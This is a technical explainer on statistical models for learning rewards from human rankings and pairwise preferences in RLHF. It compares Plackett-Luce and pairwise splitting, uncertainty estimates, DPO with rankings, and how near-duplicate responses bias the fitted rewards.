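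The robustness checks compared the fitted means across languages, wordings, option labels and sampling settings. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the means fitted at different sampling temperatures had correlations above 0.99. GPT-4o's means changed more with the number of answers per prompt. These checks show that the means are reproducible, but not that the noise model is correct.

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, wrote 144 teaching scenarios and fitted the same model to comparisons of every possible pair. He asked GPT-5.1 to choose between the scenarios in each of the 10,296 pairs ten times, for a total of 102,960 queries. The preference model has only 286 free parameters, and its fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the observed majority preferences. The observed probability for each pair is still imprecise. If the true preference is 90%, ten independent answers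 give a standard error of 9.5 percentage points.

### Uncertainty about the reward

A reward estimate can be uncertain even if the labellers' choices contain little noise. Collecting more comparisons reduces uncertainty about a mean reward, but doesn't make the judgements more consistent. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* separates the two by assuming the same noise variance σ² in every judgement and using its Gaussian process to track how uncertain each language model's reward is.

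The probit's closed-form prediction requires a Gaussian belief about the rewards, but after a few votes the distribution of plausible rewards is no longer Gaussian. CUPID therefore uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces this distribution with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The predicted probability that the user will prefer model A to model B is then

Φ((m_A − m_B)/√(2σ² + V_A + V_B − 2C))

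where m_A and m_B are the estimated rewards, V_A and V_B are the variances of those estimates, and C is their covariance. Suppose the estimated gap is 1 and 2σ² = 1. With no uncertainty about the rewards, the prediction is 84%. If each estimate has a variance of 0.5 and the estimates are independent, it falls to 76%. If their covariance is 0.4, it is 82%, because errors that affect both models equally don't change the gap.

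CUPID uses the same uncertainty to choose which models to show next. It adds a multiple of each estimate's standard deviation to the estimated reward, so it favours models that seem good or that the user has rarely judged. Using the variance of the user's judgements for this bonus would be a mistake, because a model that the user judges inconsistently would keep its bonus however often the user saw it.

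The method also allows for several hidden objectives, such as low cost or short answers. It keeps a separate set of rewards for each and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the objectives that best predict the user's choices. This is practical for choosing from a limited pool of models, but a reward model must constantly score new responses, and maintaining covariances between all of them would take much more computation.

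### Learning a whole distribution of rewards

The noise can be non-Gaussian and can differ in shape between responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a language model to output a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability of preferring one response is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution exceeds one drawn from the other's. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. For arbitrary continuous distributions, the preference probability has no closed form and requires random sampling, so the paper uses discrete ratings to compute it as a short sum.

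This can represent a response that some people love and others hate. It also permits majority cycles, which neither a single link nor independent Gaussian noise with separate variances can produce. Suppose response A is equally likely to be rated 2, 4 or 9, response B to be rated 1, 6 or 8, and response C to be rated 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three have an average rating of 5, so optimising the average rating favours none of them.

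The paper's loss counts only strict wins. If two responses both have a uniform distribution over five ratings, each beats the other with probability 0.4, and they tie with probability 0.2. Training on this loss moves the chosen response's distribution towards the highest rating and the rejected response's towards the lowest. With one label per pair, a narrow distribution may therefore result from the loss rather than from agreement among labellers.

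The 32-billion-parameter version scored an average of 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model. The two models differ in more than their loss functions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning a distribution.

Lochab and Zhang add a small network to an existing reward model to learn a distribution of rewards for each response. Maximum likelihood would require an integral over all rewards to make the probabilities add up to 1. Approximating this integral gave unstable or poor results in their early experiments, so they trained the network to distinguish rewards close to the original score from artificial alternatives. Their method raised the average win rate on one reward-model benchmark from 42.7% to 46.0%. The training scores came from a reward model already trained with the logistic loss, so the learned distribution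 describes plausible values of those scores and does not provide a new estimate of the noise in labellers' choices.

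## Training on rankings of several responses

A labeller who has already read a prompt can rank several responses to it with little extra effort. The developer then has to turn the ranking into a loss. Pairwise splitting breaks the ranking into all the pairwise comparisons it implies and applies an ordinary link function to each one, while the Plackett-Luce likelihood assigns a single probability to the whole ranking.

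### How InstructGPT used rankings

The best-known example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label its data and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt in order to collect comparisons faster. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts.

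A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. OpenAI trained its reward model on the average logistic loss over these pairs:

loss = −[2/(K(K − 1))] · Σ log F(r_w − r_l)

The sum covers every pair in the ranking, F is the logistic link, and r_w and r_l are the rewards of the higher-placed and lower-placed responses. InstructGPT used pairwise splitting rather than the Plackett-Luce model, even though its labellers produced rankings. Pairwise splitting treats the 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine as if a labeller had made each one separately.

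OpenAI kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch element. When it shuffled them into a single dataset instead, the reward model overfitted in one pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs can update the model on it eight times. Grouping the pairs removed the overfitting and improved accuracy on validation data. It also saved computation, because the model scores each response once instead of eight times.

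Lambert explains that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the total loss simply because they generate more pairs.

The Plackett-Luce loss also processes a whole ranking at once, so it has the same advantages as grouped pairs. In an experiment that compared it with shuffled pairs, the benefit of grouping would look like a benefit of the likelihood.

### The Plackett-Luce loss for a whole ranking

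Let r_1, …, r_K be the rewards of the responses in ranked order, from best to worst. The three-response formula given earlier then becomes

P = ∏ e^(r_k) / (e^(r_k) + e^(r_(k+1)) + … + e^(r_K)), for k = 1 to K − 1

The loss is −log P, which is a sum of K − 1 terms, one for each choice. Each term is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that predicts which of the remaining responses the labeller picked. The gradient of a term with respect to a response's reward is the predicted probability of picking that response, minus 1 if the labeller picked it.

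Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of ln 4, ln 2 and 0, so that e^r is 4, 2 and 1, and the labeller ranks them A, B, C. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of this ranking is 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.381. The table shows the gradient of the loss with respect to each reward. Training raises a reward when its gradient is negative.

| Response | Choosing A from all three | Choosing B over C | Plackett-Luce total | Pairwise loss, summed |
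|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.43 | – | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| B | +0.29 | −0.33 | −0.05 | 0 |
| C | +0.14 | +0.33 | +0.48 | +0.53 |

The pairwise loss counts A's first place as two separate wins, with a pull of 1/3 from beating B and 1/5 from beating C. The Plackett-Luce loss counts it as one event with a pull of 3/7, and B and C share the opposite push in proportion to their predicted chances of coming first. In the pairwise loss, B's defeat by A and its win over C have the same predicted probability, so their effects on B's reward cancel. In the Plackett-Luce loss, B's reward rises slightly because the downward push from missing first place is only 2/7, less than the upward pull of 1/3 from beating C.

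The pairwise loss is not the negative logarithm of a ranking's probability. The three pairs have probabilities of 2/3, 4/5 and 2/3, whose product is 0.356. Such products for all six possible rankings add up to only 0.822, because three independent judgements would form a cycle the other 17.8% of the time, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. Statisticians call such a product a composite likelihood. Each factor is a correct probability if the model holds, but the product ignores the dependence between them.

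The gradients also differ in overall size. InstructGPT's formula averages over the three pairs, which reduces the pairwise gradients for A and C to −0.18 and +0.18. A developer who switches losses should therefore retune the learning rate before comparing them.

### Misplaced responses at the top and bottom

The Plackett-Luce loss treats a bad response ranked first very differently from a good response ranked last. Suppose eight of nine responses have equal rewards and the ninth has a reward 4 higher or lower. The table shows what happens when a labeller puts the ninth response at the wrong end of the ranking.

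| Misplaced response | Plackett-Luce probability of that place | Plackett-Luce pull on it | Summed pairwise pull on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 below the others, ranked first | 1 in 440 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| 4 above the others, ranked last | 1 in 3.7 billion | 7.4 | 7.9 |

The cause is the shape of the Gumbel distribution. Its right tail is long, so a bad response can occasionally seem excellent, but its left tail is short, so an excellent response almost never seems terrible. In the loss for a ranking of nine responses, the labeller chooses the first response once and passes over the last one eight times.

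The pairwise loss has no such asymmetry, because the difference between two Gumbel errors is symmetric. If labellers accidentally drag responses to the wrong end of a list equally often in both directions, the Plackett-Luce loss gives too much weight to good responses placed at the bottom.

A lapse rate helps here, as it does with pairs. The developer can assume that a share ε of rankings are random, with each possible order having probability 1/K!. With ε = 0.1, the pull on the bad response at the top falls from 1.0 to 0.16, and the pull on the good response at the bottom almost vanishes. This keeps one ranking from dominating an update, although a ranking with a single misplaced response isn't really random.

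### How much information splitting loses

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two losses mathematically. They assumed that the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. In a language model, these features would be the network's final internal state, which stays fixed while only the reward layer is trained.

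Under these assumptions, both estimators converge to the true weights, with an error that shrinks like √(d/n) for n rankings. With enough data, the full likelihood has the smaller variance, as statistical theory predicts for maximum likelihood when the model is correct. Zhu and colleagues' error bounds for finite data favor the other estimator, since only the bound for the full likelihood grows with K, but they think this is probably because their proof is loose.

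They also ran simulations with three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both errors fell as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine responses than with four.

When all the responses have equal rewards, we can calculate the advantage of the full likelihood over pairwise splitting. A choice from m responses provides 2(1 − 1/m) times as much information as one independent comparison, and adding this up over the successive choices in a ranking gives the information in the whole ranking. Under pairwise splitting, a ranking of K responses provides as much information as 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) independent comparisons. The last two columns of the table show how many more rankings pairwise splitting needs to match the precision of the full likelihood. The Gaussian column assumes Gaussian noise and a probit link.

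| Responses ranked | Implied pairs | Independent comparisons, full likelihood | Independent comparisons, splitting | Extra rankings, Gumbel noise | Extra rankings, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 12% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 14% | 1.1% |

Splitting needs at most a third more rankings under Gumbel noise and about 5% more under Gaussian noise, however long the rankings are. These figures change somewhat when the rewards are unequal. In the example with A, B and C, splitting needs 4.7% more rankings to estimate the gap between A and C equally well.

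A ranking contains much less information than its implied pairs would if they were independent. For example, a ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairs but is worth about 12 independent comparisons. Treating all 36 as independent makes standard errors too small, so resampling whole prompts is a safer way to measure uncertainty.

The calculation also suggests weighting pairs differently from InstructGPT, which averages over the pairs in each ranking. That average gives a ranking of nine the same total weight as a ranking of four, although it contains three times as much information. When the responses are similar in quality, the rewards are most precise if each pair's weight is proportional to 1/(K + 1). A pair from a ranking of nine would then count half as much as a pair from a ranking of four, whereas in InstructGPT it counts one sixth as much. However, the calculation leaves out overfitting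 to individual prompts, which OpenAI was also trying to prevent.

Rankings are attractive mainly because they save reading. A labeller who ranks four responses reads four texts and provides the equivalent of 3.8 comparisons. Collecting that many comparisons from separate pairs of new responses would require reading nearly eight texts. But separate pairs can cover more prompts, while a ranking covers only one, and that may matter more to a reward model that must generalise. Long rankings are also difficult for people. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven options, while InstructGPT's longest lists had nine.

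A more efficient loss doesn't make up for gaps in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the one with the highest fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects. The data rarely include one of the responses, so its reward remains uncertain. They address this by lowering the estimated reward of poorly covered responses. The example uses pairwise comparisons, but they note that the problem persists with rankings.

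### Which pairs a developer can keep

Keeping only a few pairs from each ranking, for instance to save computation, can bias the fitted rewards even when the model of the labeller is correct, because selecting pairs by their position in the ranking also selects for particular errors. A method of splitting rankings into pairs is consistent if its fitted rewards approach the true ones as the number of rankings grows.

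Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, showed that some ways of splitting rankings into pairs give consistent estimates under the Plackett-Luce model and others do not. They estimated the rewards by matching statistics of the pairs rather than by maximising a likelihood. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, studied the same question for a wider class of ranking models.

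*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) gives the exact conditions for pairwise likelihoods like InstructGPT's. Under the Plackett-Luce model, if the developer compares the response in some position with one lower-placed response, the developer must compare it with all of them, at the same weight. Different positions can have different weights. Under Gaussian noise, every pair of positions must have the same weight. The table applies these rules to rankings of three or more responses.

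| Pairs kept from each ranking | Plackett-Luce labellers, logistic link | Gaussian labellers, probit link |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Consistent | Consistent |
| The best response against each of the others | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Neighbouring positions only | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| The best response against the worst only | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Comparing the best response with each of the others works under Plackett-Luce because the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on the other responses in the list. This isn't true with Gaussian errors. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. B then comes first in 22.4% of rankings and C in 4.7%. The developer keeps a comparison of B with C only when one of them comes first, so B wins 82.6% of the comparisons kept, although it would win only 76.0% of direct comparisons.

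Keeping only the best and worst responses from each ranking exaggerates the reward gaps between responses. In the Plackett-Luce example with e^r equal to 4, 2 and 1, the labeller puts A first and C last in 8 of 21 rankings on average, and C first and A last in 1 of 21. A therefore beats C in 89% of the retained comparisons between them, compared with 80% when all pairs are kept.

| Pair | True reward gap | Gap fitted to best-against-worst pairs |
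|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| B and C | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| A and C | 1.39 | 2.08 |

Held-out pairs selected in the same way would show no error, as in the earlier chain of comparisons, because the fitted gaps still add up exactly. The order of the responses is right, but A now seems further above B than B is above C. Adjusting the KL penalty can correct the overall exaggeration but not the uneven spacing.

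If the labeller only picks a favourite, the developer doesn't know the order of the other responses and can't use the pairs among them. Under Plackett-Luce, the developer can fit the model using only the first factor of the likelihood, and comparing the favourite with each of the others also gives consistent estimates. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) extends this use of pairs to other incomplete rankings. With Gaussian noise, the developer has to calculate the probability that the favourite comes first.

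A complete split also gives some protection against a wrong link. It compares every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, so each prompt has a balanced design. By the earlier proof, a wrong link can't reverse the order of the responses if the model can give each one its own reward. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood has the same protection when the true noise is Gaussian, since swapping two wrongly ordered rewards would again make the rankings more probable.

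The two losses can still space the rewards differently. If labellers have Gaussian noise and responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, fitting the logistic link to all pairs gives a gap of 1.19 between each response and the next. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood gives 1.19 between A and B but 1.11 between B and C, because it assumes asymmetric Gumbel noise when the labellers' noise is symmetric.

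Zhao and Xia also compared precision and speed in simulations with complete rankings of 10 items. Under Plackett-Luce, an approximation to the full likelihood was more precise but slower than either of two pairwise methods. The time saved by pairwise methods matters less when training a reward model, because scoring the responses takes far more computation than either the full-ranking or the pairwise loss, and both losses need only one score per response. In *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, Han and Xu (2023) study the same trade-off as the number of ranked items grows, and prove that several kinds of likelihood give consistent estimates if the comparisons connect the items well enough.

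### When one labeller's judgements are not independent

The value of a long ranking depends on the assumption that the labeller makes an independent error for each response. Under this assumption, comparisons in a Plackett-Luce ranking that share no response, such as A against B and C against D, are independent, so a ranking of K responses contains about K/2 independent comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use this independence to reduce the number of queries a learning algorithm needs.

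To learn how often a labeller prefers A to B, Wang and colleagues' algorithm can put several copies of each response into one list. If the list contains five copies of A and five of B, the ranking gives five independent comparisons under the Plackett-Luce (PL) model, so the algorithm needs only a fifth as many questions. They warn that this benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model", because a person is unlikely to judge each pair of copies independently.

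The same problem arises in any random-utility model with independent errors, including Plackett-Luce and Thurstone's model with uncorrelated Gaussian noise, because comparisons that share no response are independent in these models. Switching to a probit link would therefore not fix it.

Less extreme cases matter more in practice. A labeller may look for factual errors on one prompt and judge style on the next, but apply the same standard to every response in a list. The comparisons within a ranking then depend on one another, so the ranking contains less information than the earlier table suggests. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If that rate applies to individual pairs, two labellers who rank the same nine responses would disagree on about 10 of the 36 pairs, and a single cause, such as different views on length, could explain many of those disagreements.

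A developer can reduce this risk by spending the labelling budget on shorter rankings from more labellers across more prompts. Very similar responses cause another problem, because the errors in judging them are unlikely to be independent.

### Fitting rankings with Gaussian noise

Thurstone's model also gives a probability for every ranking, but there is no simple formula for it. For the ranking A, B, C, both U_A − U_B and U_B − U_C must be positive. With K responses, there are K − 1 differences between neighbours in the ranking, and the ranking's probability is the integral of their joint normal density over the region where all are positive. Consecutive differences share a response, so they are correlated, with correlation −½ if the errors are independent and have equal variance. The integral therefore doesn't split into separate factors.

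The probability of ranking three responses in the order A, B, C can be calculated with a single integral. If B has a perceived value of u, then A must be above u and C below it, and these two events are independent. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over u gives a probability of 0.536. A ranking of nine responses needs an eight-dimensional integral.

Drawing random errors many times and counting how often the ranking appears gives a poor estimate of its probability when the list is long. With nine equally good responses, each ranking has a probability of 1 in 362,880, so a million draws produce fewer than three matches on average. The method also gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the rewards usually leaves the count unchanged.

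Econometricians use a better simulator, GHK, named after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane. It draws the differences one at a time, restricts each draw to the range consistent with the ranking, and multiplies the probabilities of falling in those ranges. Averaging the products over many runs gives an estimate that changes smoothly with the rewards. The estimated probability is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, so training needs enough runs to keep this bias small.

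If the errors are independent, a program can calculate the probability of a ranking without simulation by working down the ranking. For every value u on a grid, it calculates the probability that the best response scores above u. It uses this result to calculate the probability that the top two are in the right order and both score above u, and so on. Each response adds one pass over the grid, so nine responses and 200 grid points need about 1,800 steps, which is very little computation compared with running a language model. If the errors are correlated, this method doesn't work and the program needs simulation.

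Zhao and Xia describe general random-utility models as hard to compute because they lack closed formulas, and recommend splitting each ranking into pairs. For Gaussian noise, the developer keeps all the pairs with equal weight and applies the probit link. In Zhao and Xia's simulations with 10 items, this method was faster and more precise than the 2014 method of Azari Soufiani and colleagues. It loses only about 1% of the information in a ranking of nine equally good responses (see the efficiency table), so the full Gaussian likelihood is rarely worth the effort for a reward model with independent errors.

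### DPO with rankings

DPO can also use the Plackett-Luce likelihood. For each response y to a prompt, let

ℓ(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

be the change in its log-probability relative to the reference policy. As with pairs, the reward is βℓ(y) plus a constant that cancels, so the loss for a ranking y_1, …, y_K is

−Σ log[ e^(βℓ(y_k)) / (e^(βℓ(y_k)) + … + e^(βℓ(y_K))) ], for k = 1 to K − 1

With two responses, this is the ordinary DPO loss. If the values of βℓ for A, B and C are ln 4, ln 2 and 0, the gradients with respect to ℓ are those from the earlier example multiplied by β. For β = 0.1, they are −0.043, −0.005 and +0.048.

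This loss and the split pairwise loss lead to the same KL-regularised policy if the labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model, the language model is flexible enough and the data are unlimited. The choice between them then affects only how much data the developer needs. If the labellers have Gaussian noise, the two losses lead to slightly different reward gaps, such as the 1.11 and 1.19 above. With β = 0.1, this difference of 0.08 becomes a difference of 0.8 in the log-odds of B over C, which more than doubles the odds.

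Both losses require the log-probability of every response under the current policy, so training on a ranking of nine responses needs much more memory than training on one pair. Keeping only the best and worst responses saves memory but introduces the bias described above.

### Full rankings and split pairs in practice

Starling-7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023, is a well-known example of training on longer rankings. Its dataset, Nectar, ranks seven responses to each prompt. Each ranking implies 21 pairwise comparisons, but it contains only about as much information as nine independent comparisons if the responses are equally good and the Plackett-Luce model holds.

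A language model can rank many responses without tiring, which changes how much effort labelling takes. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested this in a simulator where a robot arm learns to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, which accepts images, ranked several pictures of the scene by progress on the task. A reward model learned from the rankings, and the robot's policy learned from the reward model.

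The researchers trained one group of reward models with the Plackett-Luce likelihood and another with the logistic loss on all the pairs implied by the rankings. Both groups used the same ranking sizes and number of queries. Two other methods showed the labelling model only two pictures at a time. One of these, RL-VLM-F, first asks for a written analysis of the pictures, so it needs two calls per comparison. The table shows average success rates over five training runs.

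| Training method | Pictures per query | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Plackett-Luce | 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Plackett-Luce | 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Split pairs | 3 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Split pairs | 4 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Split pairs | 5 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Single pairs | 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F | 2 | 92% | 39% | 28% |

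Averaged over all tasks and ranking sizes, Plackett-Luce succeeded 52% of the time and split pairs 54%. The largest difference was on the button task with five pictures, where Plackett-Luce succeeded 26% of the time and split pairs 7%. The p-value for that difference was 0.045 before Katkuri and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, and 0.405 after. None of the nine matched comparisons was significant after the correction.

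Their discussion presents the button result as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help. The table gives little support for this, since split pairs had the higher average in six of the nine comparisons. But it doesn't show that the losses are equally good either, because success rates varied widely between runs. The standard errors reached 22 percentage points, far too large to detect an efficiency gain of the size calculated above.

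In the same experiment, single pairs, Plackett-Luce and split pairs all used four calls to the labelling model per training round. With five pictures per call, the ranking methods received labels on 20 pictures per round, compared with 8 for single pairs, yet single pairs did about as well, with an average success rate of 55%. Katkuri and colleagues suggest that longer lists may include pictures too similar to rank reliably, so the extra labels may have been noisier. A comparison at equal computation would also need to count the pictures processed, because longer queries take more computation.

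On the drawer task, the researchers also tried using only one ranking of three pictures per round. This cut the number of calls from 728 to 182, but average success fell to 49% with Plackett-Luce and 55% with split pairs. Success in individual split-pair runs ranged from 0% to 100%. Plackett-Luce matched or beat RL-VLM-F in two of five runs with an eighth as many calls, but its average success was 43 percentage points lower.

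Katkuri and colleagues also summarise theoretical work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who show that longer rankings can reduce the number of samples needed if the algorithm chooses informative items to rank. In that work too, splitting the rankings into pairs took less computation than using the Plackett-Luce likelihood and performed better in experiments. The robot study used randomly chosen pictures, so it didn't test whether longer rankings help when the algorithm chooses informative ones.

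## When the responses in a ranking resemble each other

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on which other responses the labeller sees. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, write this property, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as

P(x from S) / P(y from S) = P(x from T) / P(y from T)

for any two responses x and y and any two sets S and T that contain both. Their example has three messages that guess someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people like dogs and cats equally, half of them should pick "dog" when the choice is between "dog" and "cat". With equal rewards, Plackett-Luce predicts that adding "feline" cuts the share of "dog" to a third, although nobody who prefers dogs has a reason to change their mind.

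Yellott's argument for Gumbel noise doesn't cover this case, where only one option has a copy. In his example, the shares stay the same because every drink appears ten times.

In a random-utility model, near-copies break IIA because their errors are not independent. A labeller who overrates a joke will also overrate the same joke with one word changed. Rankings of language-model responses often contain near-copies, because developers tend to sample several responses to a prompt from a single model. Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that RLHF often reduces the diversity of a model's outputs. A developer who collects new rankings of a model's responses after RLHF should therefore expect more near-copies than in the first round.

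### One set of judgements, three rewards

Suppose A and A′ are near-copies and B is a different response of equal quality. Labellers put B first in half the rankings and last in the other half, and order the two copies at random. The table shows B's reward relative to A under three ways of using these judgements.

| Data and loss | Reward of B relative to A |
|---|---|
| All pairs, logistic link | 0 |
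| Best response only, Plackett-Luce | +0.69 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | −0.25 |

Pairwise comparisons correctly give all three responses the same reward, since B beats A half the time and A beats A′ half the time. If labellers report only their favourite, B gets half of the votes and each copy gets a quarter. The odds of B over A are then 2 to 1, and the fitted gap is ln 2, or 0.69. With n copies, the gap would be ln n.

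For the full rankings, let v be e^r for B and set it to 1 for both copies. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood is

½ log v − log(v + 2) − ½ log(v + 1)

which is highest when 2v² + v − 2 = 0. The positive solution is v = (√17 − 1)/4 = 0.78, so B's reward is −0.25. The gradients explain the sign. At equal rewards, a first place pulls B's reward up by 2/3. A last place pulls it down by 1/3 when the labeller passes over B for the top position, and by another 1/2 when the labeller passes over B again. The loss counts these as two separate pieces of evidence, although one low opinion of B caused both.

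The labellers' opinions are the same in all three rows, but the resulting policies would differ greatly. With λ = 0.1, the top-choice rewards multiply the policy's odds of producing B rather than A by 1,024, and the full-ranking rewards divide them by about 12.

Plackett-Luce counts copies in the same way when people choose between sets of responses. Cai and Zheng study systems that offer a user several responses to pick from. In one of their preference models, a set's chance of winning is proportional to the sum of e^r over its members. Ten copies of a response would then beat a single, equally good response 91% of the time, even though the nine extra copies give the user nothing new. They also analyse users who each have a fixed ranking of the responses, and for those users adding copies to a set doesn't raise its chance of winning.

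### Ranking from the best or from the worst

Plackett-Luce also assumes that the labeller works from the top of the list down. A labeller might instead pick the worst response, then the worst of those that remain, with probabilities proportional to e^(−r). This corresponds to the reversed Gumbel noise described earlier, so it gives the same probabilities as best-first ranking for every pair, but different probabilities for whole rankings. In the table, responses A, B and C have e^r equal to 4, 2 and 1.

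| Ranking | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.048 |

For the ranking A, C, B, the best-first probability is 4/7 × 1/3 = 0.190. Working from the bottom, the labeller removes B first with probability 2/7 and then C with probability 4/5, which gives 0.229.

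The direction also matters for near-copies. If the developer fits the worst-first model to the full rankings of A, A′ and B, B's reward is +0.25 instead of −0.25.

A finished ranking doesn't show which procedure the labeller followed. Someone who drags responses into place may start with an obvious winner or failure, or with whichever response is at the top of the screen, and someone who scores each response before sorting them follows neither procedure. If the labelling software records the order of placements, the developer can check it. Otherwise, the developer can fit both models and compare their likelihoods on held-out rankings. For the three responses in the table, about 120 rankings would be enough to tell the two procedures apart with 80% power if the rewards were known. That is far fewer than the number of votes needed to distinguish logistic from probit.

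Two approaches avoid having to choose whether a ranking is built from best to worst or from worst to best. One is Thurstone's model with independent Gaussian errors, which gives the same probabilities in both directions because the errors are symmetric. The other is to split each ranking into all its pairs, which recovers the right rewards under either Plackett-Luce procedure because both give the same pairwise probabilities.

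### How copies can reward the less popular answer

Xu and colleagues show that near-copies can make a reward model favour responses that most people dislike. They assume two kinds of message and two kinds of person. In their main example, 60% of people like the first kind of message, 40% like the second, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the kind they like.

Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of message, 40% prefer another, and every query shows two messages of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The two popular messages split the 60% and get 30% each, while the unpopular message gets 40%. Plackett-Luce fits these shares exactly by giving the unpopular kind a reward ln(4/3) = 0.29 higher than the popular kind. If queries instead show one message of each kind, the same people's choices give the unpopular kind a reward 0.41 lower, which correctly ranks it below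 the popular kind.

The general result compares two shares. At equal rewards, Plackett-Luce expects each kind to win in proportion to the number of its messages on offer. If the popular kind wins less often than that, its fitted reward is too low. Suppose the model that generates the messages produces the popular kind with probability ζ. In queries of K messages that contain both kinds, the average share of the popular kind is

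(ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K)

The reward order is wrong whenever the share of people who like the popular kind is below this value. For pairs the value is always ½, so a majority is enough to make the order correct. For ζ = 0.8, which Xu and colleagues use in their simulations, the value is 60% with three messages and 66% with four, and it approaches 80% as the lists grow. The incentive is perverse because a model that produces the popular kind more often also fills the lists with more copies of it, which lowers the reward for that kind.

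Xu and colleagues prove that both reward learning and DPO then drive the probability of the popular kind to zero as the data grow. The probability falls this far partly because their objective multiplies the reward by the number of queries but keeps the KL coefficient fixed, so the penalty becomes negligible. Without that multiplication, and with λ fixed at 0.1, the gap of 0.29 would still cause a serious error, multiplying the odds of the unpopular kind by about 18.

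They also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 longer, more informative ones. GPT-4 also labelled the data, with instructions to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise answers 30% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of queries, however many answers were offered. Each training set had 800 queries.

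When the queries contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When they contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score GPT-3.5 higher. This is expected, because the three GPT-4 answers split a 70% share. Each gets about 23%, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer, so GPT-4's fitted reward is 0.25 lower. With two answers from each model, GPT-4's fitted reward would have been 0.85 higher, so the unequal number of answers causes the reversal.

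The experiment shows how the loss behaves when IIA fails, but it is weak evidence of how often human labellers violate IIA. Xu and colleagues report results for one prompt, though they say others gave similar results, and both the labeller and the three-to-one design were artificial. For evidence from other fields, *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Benson and colleagues that found IIA violations in many datasets of human choices.

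Xu and colleagues describe a related failure that occurs even with pairs. Inclusive learning, a method for reproducing the diversity of people's preferences, treats the log-probability of a message as its reward. If 60% of people prefer any message of the first kind to any of the second, each message of the first kind ends up 1.5 times as probable as each of the second. The policy then produces the first kind 60% of the time, as intended, when there are ten messages of each kind, but only 13% of the time when there are ten of the first and 100 of the second. The method would therefore favour long answers, because there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one. SLiC, an earlier method, has the same flaw.

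DPO on pairs avoids this problem because it measures each response's probability relative to the reference policy, which has already divided its probability among the different wordings.

### Near-copies in pairwise data

Comparing responses in pairs protects against near-copies only if one set of rewards can explain the votes. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that Xu and colleagues mainly studied two types of people choosing among three or more responses. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, if labellers disagree, adding a near-copy can also substantially change the usual Bradley-Terry fit to pairs.

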